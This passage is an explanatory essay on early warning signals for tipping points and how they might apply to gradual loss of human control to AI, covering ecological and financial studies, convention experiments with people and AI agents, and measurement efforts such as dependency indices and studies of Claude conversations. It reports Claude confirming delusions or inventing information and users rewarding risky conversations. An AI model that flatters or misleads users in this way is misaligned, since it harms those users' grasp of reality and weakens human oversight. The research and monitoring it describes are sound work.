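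*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. Critical slowing down is characteristic of only the first, in which a gradual change in conditions makes the old equilibrium disappear. In the second, a large shock pushes the system out of an equilibrium that is still quite stable. In the third, conditions change faster than the system can follow. For example, a profession that could retrain its members for a new technology over 20 years might fall apart if the technology arrived in two, even if a workable arrangement existed at every stage.

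Even gradual change is difficult to forecast usefully. Ashwin and colleagues say that conditions have to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers, random shocks have to stay small, and researchers need a reliable estimate of stability. The trend also has to continue. If c climbed to 0.9 and then fell because someone invented a better way to check notes, an alarm based on the climb would have been false.

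Their simulations are also relevant to the fear that one disruption could set off another. When a slow system pushes a faster one over its tipping point, the warning for the faster one may come only after the slow one has started to tip. For example, a profession's ten-year decline might cause an insurance market that relied on its experts to collapse within weeks. Someone who studied only the insurance market might see no warning until the profession was already failing, no matter how long AI had been weakening both.

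### Lakes, brains and beehives

In one of the best field tests, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), Dakos, Boulton and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of them.

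That record may make the signals look more reliable than they are, because researchers often test them on systems that they already know have tipped. Ashwin and colleagues warn that researchers can choose data, filters and thresholds that give accurate signals of past tipping points but then fail on future ones. Later research has also cast doubt on some early examples. Scheffer and his colleagues had listed epileptic seizures among the promising cases, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) did not find the expected signal.

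A fairer test includes systems that didn't collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside the hives of ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five colonies had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. The study scored each indicator by the chance that it would rank a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5.

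| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation between readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The signals of critical slowing down did little or no better than guessing, because they also appeared in healthy hives. The plain average did best, but with only ten hives, even its score of 0.66 could be luck. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that does slow down before it collapses. A year of simulated data gave no lasting signal, and the signals became statistically significant only after about four years, while mites can destroy a colony in one or two.

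In the simulated colonies, the number of bees shrinks steadily as more foragers die, so the average shows the decline. Stack Overflow's decline was also visible from a count of questions. Studying the fluctuations makes more sense when the quantity people care about stays level until it collapses.

Hive temperature was also a poor measure of a colony's strength. In some hives it stayed stable for weeks while the bees were dying. Social statistics can mislead in the same way. American courts kept finishing the same share of cases within 180 days while the work in each case grew. But Proverbio and colleagues point out that an unreliable alarm could still be useful if it came a month early and gave the beekeeper time to act.

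### Stock markets and bitcoin

Financial markets provide the longest records of human behaviour for such tests. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues examined 115 years of daily data for the Dow Jones share index. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the correlation between successive days showed little or no upward trend, but the variance rose strongly. In the formula, s grew while k stayed about the same. Guttal and colleagues conclude that increasingly large shocks pushed the market into crashes while it was still far from its tipping point.

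The variance might then serve as a warning by itself. It rose strongly 16 times in those 115 years. Nine of the rises preceded crises, including all four major crashes, and the other seven did not. But the timing was poor. One signal began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash.

Unlike Guttal and colleagues, Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues (2014) report signs of slowing down, in a bubble linked to the global financial crisis, in *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets*. Such results may disagree partly because crashes differ, as a study of bitcoin futures suggests. Traders in this market borrow heavily, and when the price falls too far, exchanges automatically sell the traders' holdings, which pushes the price down further. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed positions worth over $19 billion in about 1.6 million accounts.

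In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) analysed seven bitcoin crashes in 39 ways each, to make sure that the result didn't depend on one choice of settings. The correlation between successive prices rose in at least two thirds of the analyses before five of the crashes, but in hardly any before the other two, which both followed sudden news about tariffs. The signal was strong before another tariff crash, in April 2025, which came around a date that traders knew in advance. This fits the theory that the signal appears only when a system approaches its tipping point gradually, but two exceptions are too few to confirm it.

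Garcia Seuma first studied only the October 2025 crash. The warning seemed to appear in traders' borrowing and orders rather than in the price, which made sense given how such crashes work. In the August 2024 crash, the pattern was reversed. Anyone who builds an alarm for courts or labour markets from one famous collapse could just as easily mistake that collapse's pattern for a general one.

The variance of the ratio of buying to selling fell before all six crashes for which there were data, although the theory predicts a rise. This fall was the only change that preceded all six. The falls in variance were too consistent to be chance when compared with 300 ordinary moments, but two of the six looked no different from a normal day. An analyst could therefore detect the pattern across many crashes and still be unable to predict the next one.

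### Better use of the same numbers

Researchers usually look for an upward trend in the variance, but a trend can appear simply because shocks are slowly getting larger. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, looks for acceleration instead. If u is a condition that is changing and u* is its tipping point, the variance near many tipping points grows in proportion to

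1/√(u* − u) or 1/(u* − u),

depending on the type. When the remaining distance shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the variance rises tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Masuda's method raises an alarm when an accelerating curve fits the data much better than a straight line does, three times in a row.

In 100 simulations of one system, the method gave an alarm before the tipping point every time. It was less reliable at locating the tipping point, which the earliest alarms placed much closer than it was. The method needs at least 1,000 readings, because an alarm requires at least ten estimates of the variance and each estimate used 100 readings. A monthly government statistic would take 83 years to provide that many, whereas a website or court that records its activity daily would take less than three.

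A researcher who doesn't have time to track one place might compare many places at one moment. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026), Masuda shows that this often goes wrong because the variance across places is the sum of lasting differences between them and temporary fluctuations, and only the fluctuations necessarily grow near a tipping point. If some courts serve big cities and others small towns, the differences in their usual backlogs may hide any growth in the fluctuations. Subtracting each court's normal backlog from its current one helps remove those differences.

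Other common indicators, such as how lopsided the distribution is, don't consistently rise or fall as a tipping point approaches. In Masuda's simulations, which included a network of jazz musicians and the American power grid, the same indicator could rise on one network and fall on another, or change direction on a single network depending on which condition caused the stress. Variance across places also doesn't change when fluctuations move every place together. This is a serious weakness when watching for disruption from AI, because a new model can reach every court in a country on the same day.

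### How large a minority it takes

None of these studies tested a custom or a convention. The better evidence on those comes from experiments. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people in random pairs saw a picture of a face and proposed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

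The researchers then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where this committed minority was 21% or less, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was 25 to 31%, most of the others switched, and at 31% all of them did. In two groups of the same size, one more committed person made the difference between failure and success.

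Before the minority arrived, each group had reliably settled on one name, so counting who followed the convention couldn't have shown how many opponents it would take to overturn it. Centola and colleagues predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which each person picks the name that worked best in about the last 12 rounds. With shorter memories, the threshold would be lower. They stress that 25% isn't universal. The participants had no attachment to the name and little money at stake, whereas people may make sacrifices to defend a real custom.

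In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI agents. Each agent chose a letter, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner's and losing 50 if it didn't. Agents could see their own last few rounds. Groups formed conventions without any instruction to agree as a group. Once a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers introduced agents committed to the other.

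The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned its convention without any committed agents. The preference for one letter was hard to detect beforehand because Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose the two letters about equally often. A slight preference appeared by the third round and grew as agents copied choices that had worked.

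These were models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may have quite different thresholds. But the range is a reason not to assume that a group of AI agents will behave as each one does when tested alone. If agents take over more of a society's buying, scheduling or reviewing, they could move the tipping point of a convention that people still appear to follow as before, though Ashery and colleagues didn't test groups that mix people and AI.

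### Opinions that people keep to themselves

The revolutions in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised both the governments that fell and many of the people who overthrew them. The economist Timur Kuran had proposed a theory that explains why in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, because each person sees a crowd of apparent supporters and concludes that speaking out would be pointless or dangerous. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then set off a chain reaction like the one in Granovetter's crowd, until a government that seemed unshakeable has lost its support.

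Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike hiding what they think, which helps explain why they stop so quickly once speaking openly seems safe. Until then, statistics on public behaviour would show nothing unusual. If almost nobody protests from one month to the next, there are hardly any fluctuations to analyse, whether 10% or 80% of people privately want change. Even East Germany's informants were of limited help, because people who hide their opinions from neighbours also do so from informants.

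Customs that AI is weakening could look stronger than they are if people hide what they do. Suppose most scientists publicly disapprove of letting AI write their peer reviews, but many do it privately. Those who still write their own will overestimate how many colleagues do the same. If a leak showed the true number, they might stop writing their own within a few months, and the leak would seem to have caused the custom's collapse.

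Researchers can measure some hidden opinions with a list experiment. They give half of a sample four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have submitted a review written by AI". If the two groups agree with an average of 2.0 and 2.6 statements, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive one, though nobody had to admit it individually. This would show that a custom had weakened, but not how close it was to its tipping point, which also depends on how many others each person would need to see give it up before doing so themselves.

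### Six false alarms for every true one

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose a government monitors 100 social patterns, of which two are near collapse. Its test catches 80% of those two and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near collapse | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not near collapse | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
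| All patterns | 11.4 | 88.6 | 100 |

Only 1.6 of the 11.4 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. Catching every pattern near collapse would raise this share only to 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 25%. The hive indicators were much less accurate than this hypothetical test.

Repeating the test produces more false alarms. If it ran every month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, it would flag 72% of the healthy patterns at least once in a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

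A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Using it only on the patterns already flagged would leave about 1.3 true alarms and 1 false one, so 57% of the alarms would be true. But tests based on variance and correlation are likely to be wrong in the same cases if both use the same readings. A better second test would use other information, such as a survey of what people give up to keep to the pattern.

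A false alarm can also cause the collapse it predicts, since a published warning could scare off the town's traders just as a rumour would.

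## What is monitored today, and what would make anyone act in time

Many slow changes show up in ordinary statistics, without any analysis of fluctuations. Anyone could look up how many questions programmers were posting on Stack Overflow, and governments have counted jobs, court cases and tax receipts for decades. People can still miss a change in these figures because they get used to it.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome: each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated how many fish had already gone. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast a baseline can shift. The study counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted in the United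 States between 2014 and 2016, and compared places whose temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold or hot, but after about five years of such temperatures they no longer remarked on them. They seemed to be comparing the weather with that of two to eight years earlier. They had not adapted to the temperatures, which still put them in a worse mood, judging by their tweets on other subjects.

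Suppose the wait for a tribunal hearing grows by two weeks every year. Someone who compares the current wait with the wait five years earlier will always see an increase of ten weeks, even after 30 years, when the total increase is 60 weeks.

AI may be changing some things too fast for people to get used to them without noticing. ChatGPT is four years old, so most adults still remember doing without it. Many people also resist getting used to it. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults reported by King's College London, 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. But their main reasons were privacy and security, which have little to do with matters such as how many trainees a law firm hires.

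### Busy officials and healthy figures

Urgent problems also push slow ones aside. The United States handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't fully replaced them when Covid arrived. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that AI could make this habit permanent. If AI systems select information that holds attention, officials will devote their money and best analysts to visible crises. They will then hand more decisions to AI to save time, and gradually lose the ability to take them back. In Sahoo's model, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from a simulation, not from data on any government, so they are an illustration of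 the idea rather than a forecast.

An institution's own figures can look healthy while its staff lose ability. *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026) cites a British trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. A ministry that sees such savings is tempted to cut junior posts, where people learn judgement. If it does, briefings still arrive on time, but fewer people can tell when a well-written one is wrong. The manager who made the cut meets this year's budget, and nobody is responsible for whether the ministry could work without the AI in five years.

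Regulators can miss this too, because the European Union's AI Act assesses AI systems one at a time. If 30 tools each do 2% of an official's work, each looks trivial on its own, but together they do 60% of it. Šucha (2026) has also written a journal article about this kind of cumulative exposure to "low-risk" systems.

Šucha proposes a dependency index. An institution would regularly test what its people can do without AI, and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. The gap alone could mislead, because it grows when the AI improves, even if people's skills haven't changed, and it can stay small while their skills decline. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the gap was only 2.9 percentage points, although the doctors' unassisted detection rate had fallen by 6 points. An institution should therefore publish the unassisted score as well as the gap, and start testing before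 it introduces the AI.

### How much influence people still have

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some already exist in a rough form:

| Indicator | Who collects it | How it could mislead | What it shows so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' share of income | statistical offices | it falls for reasons other than AI | a record low in the US, after a decline that began before ChatGPT |
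| AI's share of GDP | no regular statistics | cheaper AI looks less important | – |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | no regular statistics | a person may approve whatever the AI proposes | – |
| Popular content made mainly by people | researchers, for a few kinds of text | detectors make mistakes, and people and AI often write together | more AI text in court complaints |
| Close relationships between people and AI | AI companies, in part | one company's users may be unusual | severe attachment is rare in conversations with Claude |
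| Complexity of laws | researchers, from published texts | AI can also explain complicated laws | growth that began long before AI |
| Whether votes change policy | political scientists, now and then | the rich had more influence before AI too | too slow to show an effect of AI yet |

AI's share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose a law firm earns $1 million from contracts and spends $20,000 on AI that does half the drafting. Measured by spending, AI accounts for 2% of that revenue. If the price of AI halves and the firm uses it for all the drafting, the figure might stay at 2% even though the lawyers do far less.

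Counting who makes the decisions is no easier. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, relies on AI agents for much of its work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents its employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Such a company could truthfully report that a person approved every decision, even though nobody had time to check most of them.

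Planting mistakes would be more informative. Airport scanners already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners are paying attention. A company could similarly mix bad recommendations in with the real ones from its AI and count how many its managers reject. This takes some time and annoys people, and someone has to remove the planted mistakes before they do harm.

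### What conversations with AI can show

Anthropic also studies how its customers use AI through its Economic Index. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the company began by sampling about a million conversations from a single week and keeping those about work. Software classifies the conversations and groups the results, which protects users' privacy. The company now samples continuously and also covers its programming agent, Claude Code. In January 2026, it introduced five basic measures, including how much the AI decides for itself.

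Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and a related product, by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 5. To produce a blog post in chat, for example, people typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude, but at least half of the Claude Code sessions that produced one contained no more than one human prompt. Such figures, tracked over a long period, might show people withdrawing from decisions before employment statistics did. They would have to be kept up to date, though, and in mid-November Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated June.

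The June report also included a survey of about 9,700 users, in which 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. People who handed whole tasks to AI reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic accepts that these answers don't rule out a loss of skill, because respondents were assessing themselves. A doctor who had started to miss growths would probably not know it. The sample was also unusual, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

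In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm more directly. They call a person disempowered if they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. One version of Claude screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a more capable version then rated how likely each remaining conversation was to disempower the user. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

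The most common severe problem was Claude confirming delusions or inventing information, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software. In some conversations, users sent messages that Claude had written to partners or relatives, then came back and said "it wasn't me". Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it.

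In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the people who give ratings may have changed too. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company that tracked only customer satisfaction would have mistaken them for good service.

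The ratings need more checking. Over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a program that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on every case except the severe ones. If Claude mistakes a false claim for a true one in a conversation, the version of Claude that rates the conversation may make the same mistake. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't track whether someone gradually stopped making their own decisions over a year.

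### Surveys, public institutes and lists of incidents

Government surveys cover people and firms that no single AI company can see. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the EU's statistical office asks firms with ten or more employees once a year. These surveys are good for tracking how widely AI has spread but much less useful for judging how much firms depend on it, because a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm run mostly by AI agents can both answer yes.

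The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that studies how society copes with AI. AISI set out the team's approach in July 2025. The team started with overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence on chatbots, crime, and instability in financial markets. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* acknowledges that the team lacks reliable data on how people use advanced AI in different sectors, and describes plans to collect some. The team chose harms it thought it could track, which is sensible for a new team but tends to leave out slow losses that nobody yet knows how to measure.

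Since then, AISI has analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what people use agents for. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* also announced 20 grants for outside work, each of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million altogether. AISI's access to information about failures looks weaker. A March 2026 parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was about how AISI systematically learns of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. In reply, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's close cooperation with AI developers but named no channel through which a power company or a hospital would report an incident.

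Volunteers and international bodies keep lists of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. These lists rely heavily on news reports, so the count can rise because there is more harm or because journalists are writing about it more. They also record only distinct events, like a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice, so they miss gradual changes, like a profession taking on a few hundred fewer trainees every year.

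### Who owns the evidence

In August, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. Outside researchers can read the companies' analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or study public collections of conversations, which overrepresent casual use. Companies that publish useful figures can also stop doing so.

That spring Anthropic had let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't veto an inconvenient finding. The Stanford group found that over half the conversations involved work with serious consequences for others or results that were hard to undo. People still set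 the direction in nearly three quarters of them.

The researchers wrote questions, which Claude answered for each conversation. They saw only the totals, not the conversations. When they practised on a public collection, they could check Claude's answers against the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the pilot.

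*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that companies let users donate their conversations to researchers, and that transparency reports describe how people use the products. Donated conversations would be easier to check, but people with something embarrassing to hide would donate fewer. Neither donations nor transparency reports would show what happens after someone closes the chat. To learn that, researchers would have to link AI use to records of jobs, health or court cases, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with their Danish survey.

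### Acting before the effects are clear

A hospital that starts using AI to read scans faces the Collingridge dilemma. It can cancel the contract cheaply in the first year, but it may not know until the eighth year whether its radiologists have lost their skills, and by then it may have trained nobody to replace those who retire.

Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, and looking hard for mistakes while they are still easy to fix. He didn't conclude that people should ban new technologies until they understand them.

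Releasing a system in stages, with some places left without it for a while, can provide early evidence of its effects. Mexico did this with a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. In 1998 it started in 320 villages chosen at random, while 186 others waited about a year and a half. More children stayed in school in the villages that had the programme, and this evidence helped it survive a change of government. The drawback was that children in the other villages went without the programme while they waited.

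Comparing groups with and without AI could have settled ongoing arguments about its effects. Shah and Levy couldn't measure AI's effect on American courts because everyone got chatbots at the same time. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in doctors' unassisted detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital group would need about 800 examinations by doctors who use AI at other times and 800 by doctors who don't use it. To find a fall to 25%, it would need about 3,400 of each.

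Staged release is a limited test here because the new system may also affect people who don't have it yet. On Freelancer.com, for example, letters written without the platform's AI tool also lost much of their value. The comparison therefore has to be between whole markets or regions, and people in the regions without the new system can still use other chatbots. Staged release is also too slow to answer some questions. A shortage of senior staff might take more than ten years to appear, and no government would keep half its hospitals waiting that long for a useful tool.

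### Practice without the machine

Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Šucha points out that most institutions adopting AI have nothing similar. Practice maintains a skill and shows whether people still have it, so it could also supply the figures for a dependency index.

Such practice may harm some patients. Suppose AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find a growth by five percentage points, and a hospital switches it off for a random 500 of its 10,000 examinations a year. Each year, doctors would miss growths in about 25 people that they would have found with AI. Even with 500 examinations, the measured rate at which doctors find growths without AI could easily be off by nearly four points, so one hospital would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to detect a modest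 decline. Testing doctors on old recordings with known answers would put no patient at risk, although doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

Deciding which skills deserve this is harder. Sharma and colleagues use navigation by the stars as their example of a skill that people can lose to GPS without having any less control over their lives. But the US Naval Academy, which had stopped teaching it, brought it back in 2015 after nearly 20 years because an enemy might attack GPS. A skill that people don't ordinarily need can still be worth keeping in case the system fails.

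If the AI never fails, the exercises waste a known amount of time each year, so they are a fairly safe response to a warning that may be false.

### Deciding the response beforehand

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough, so nobody has to agree on what to do during the crash. Governments could set up similar automatic responses to slower changes. US states, for example, automatically pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment passes a threshold, but these payments can stop while unemployment is still high. Under the main rule, the unemployment rate among insured workers has to be at least 5%, and at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. If the rate jumps to 8% and stays there, the extra weeks stop within about two years, because 8% is no longer far enough above the average. In December 2010 Congress had to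 let states look back three years instead, because the recession had lasted long enough to raise the two-year average.

A threshold for AI should therefore compare current figures with those from a fixed set of years. For example, a law could subsidise training whenever a profession recruits 30% fewer people than its 2015–2019 average for two years in a row. In the earlier example, where firms halved their intake and noticed the shortage in year 15, the subsidy would begin after year two.

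An ordinary recession could also set off the alarm. Needlessly subsidising two years' recruits in that profession, at $55,000 each per year for three years, would cost about $825 million, though it would at least leave more trained people. A false alarm that banned AI from the profession would do much more damage. Because most alarms about rare events are false, the first threshold should trigger something cheap, such as a proper count or a test of unassisted skills. Anything expensive should require a second, different kind of evidence. Employers would have a reason to relabel their junior staff, so somebody has to audit the count.

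Nobody knows where to set thresholds for the larger indicators. Kulveit and colleagues say research is needed to find the levels at which human influence becomes critically weak. They also discuss stronger measures, including limits on AI's ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect these to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more income companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by getting round it.

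### Keeping people in reserve

An institution can also keep more people than it needs while the AI works. Suppose ten spare analysts cost a ministry €1 million a year. If a failure has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, they are worth paying for if they would prevent a loss of more than €20 million when it happens. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of bodies that work on prevention, so that the money can't be diverted to a crisis elsewhere, and openly accepts the waste. Legislators who are short of money will find this spending hard to defend after ten years without a failure.

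The reserve should go where mistakes are hardest to see. Šucha thinks AI is safe for sorting sources and for forecasts that people can check against events every day. He would still have people draft the options that go to a minister, because no one can tell from later events whether a different wording would have led to a better decision.

Sweden keeps cash available as something like a reserve, though most Swedes have stopped using it. Since 2021 the law has required the largest banks to provide cash services, so that nearly everyone lives within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw money. If electronic payments failed, people could still get banknotes, but the law didn't oblige shops to accept them. The central bank has argued that shops selling essential goods should have to.
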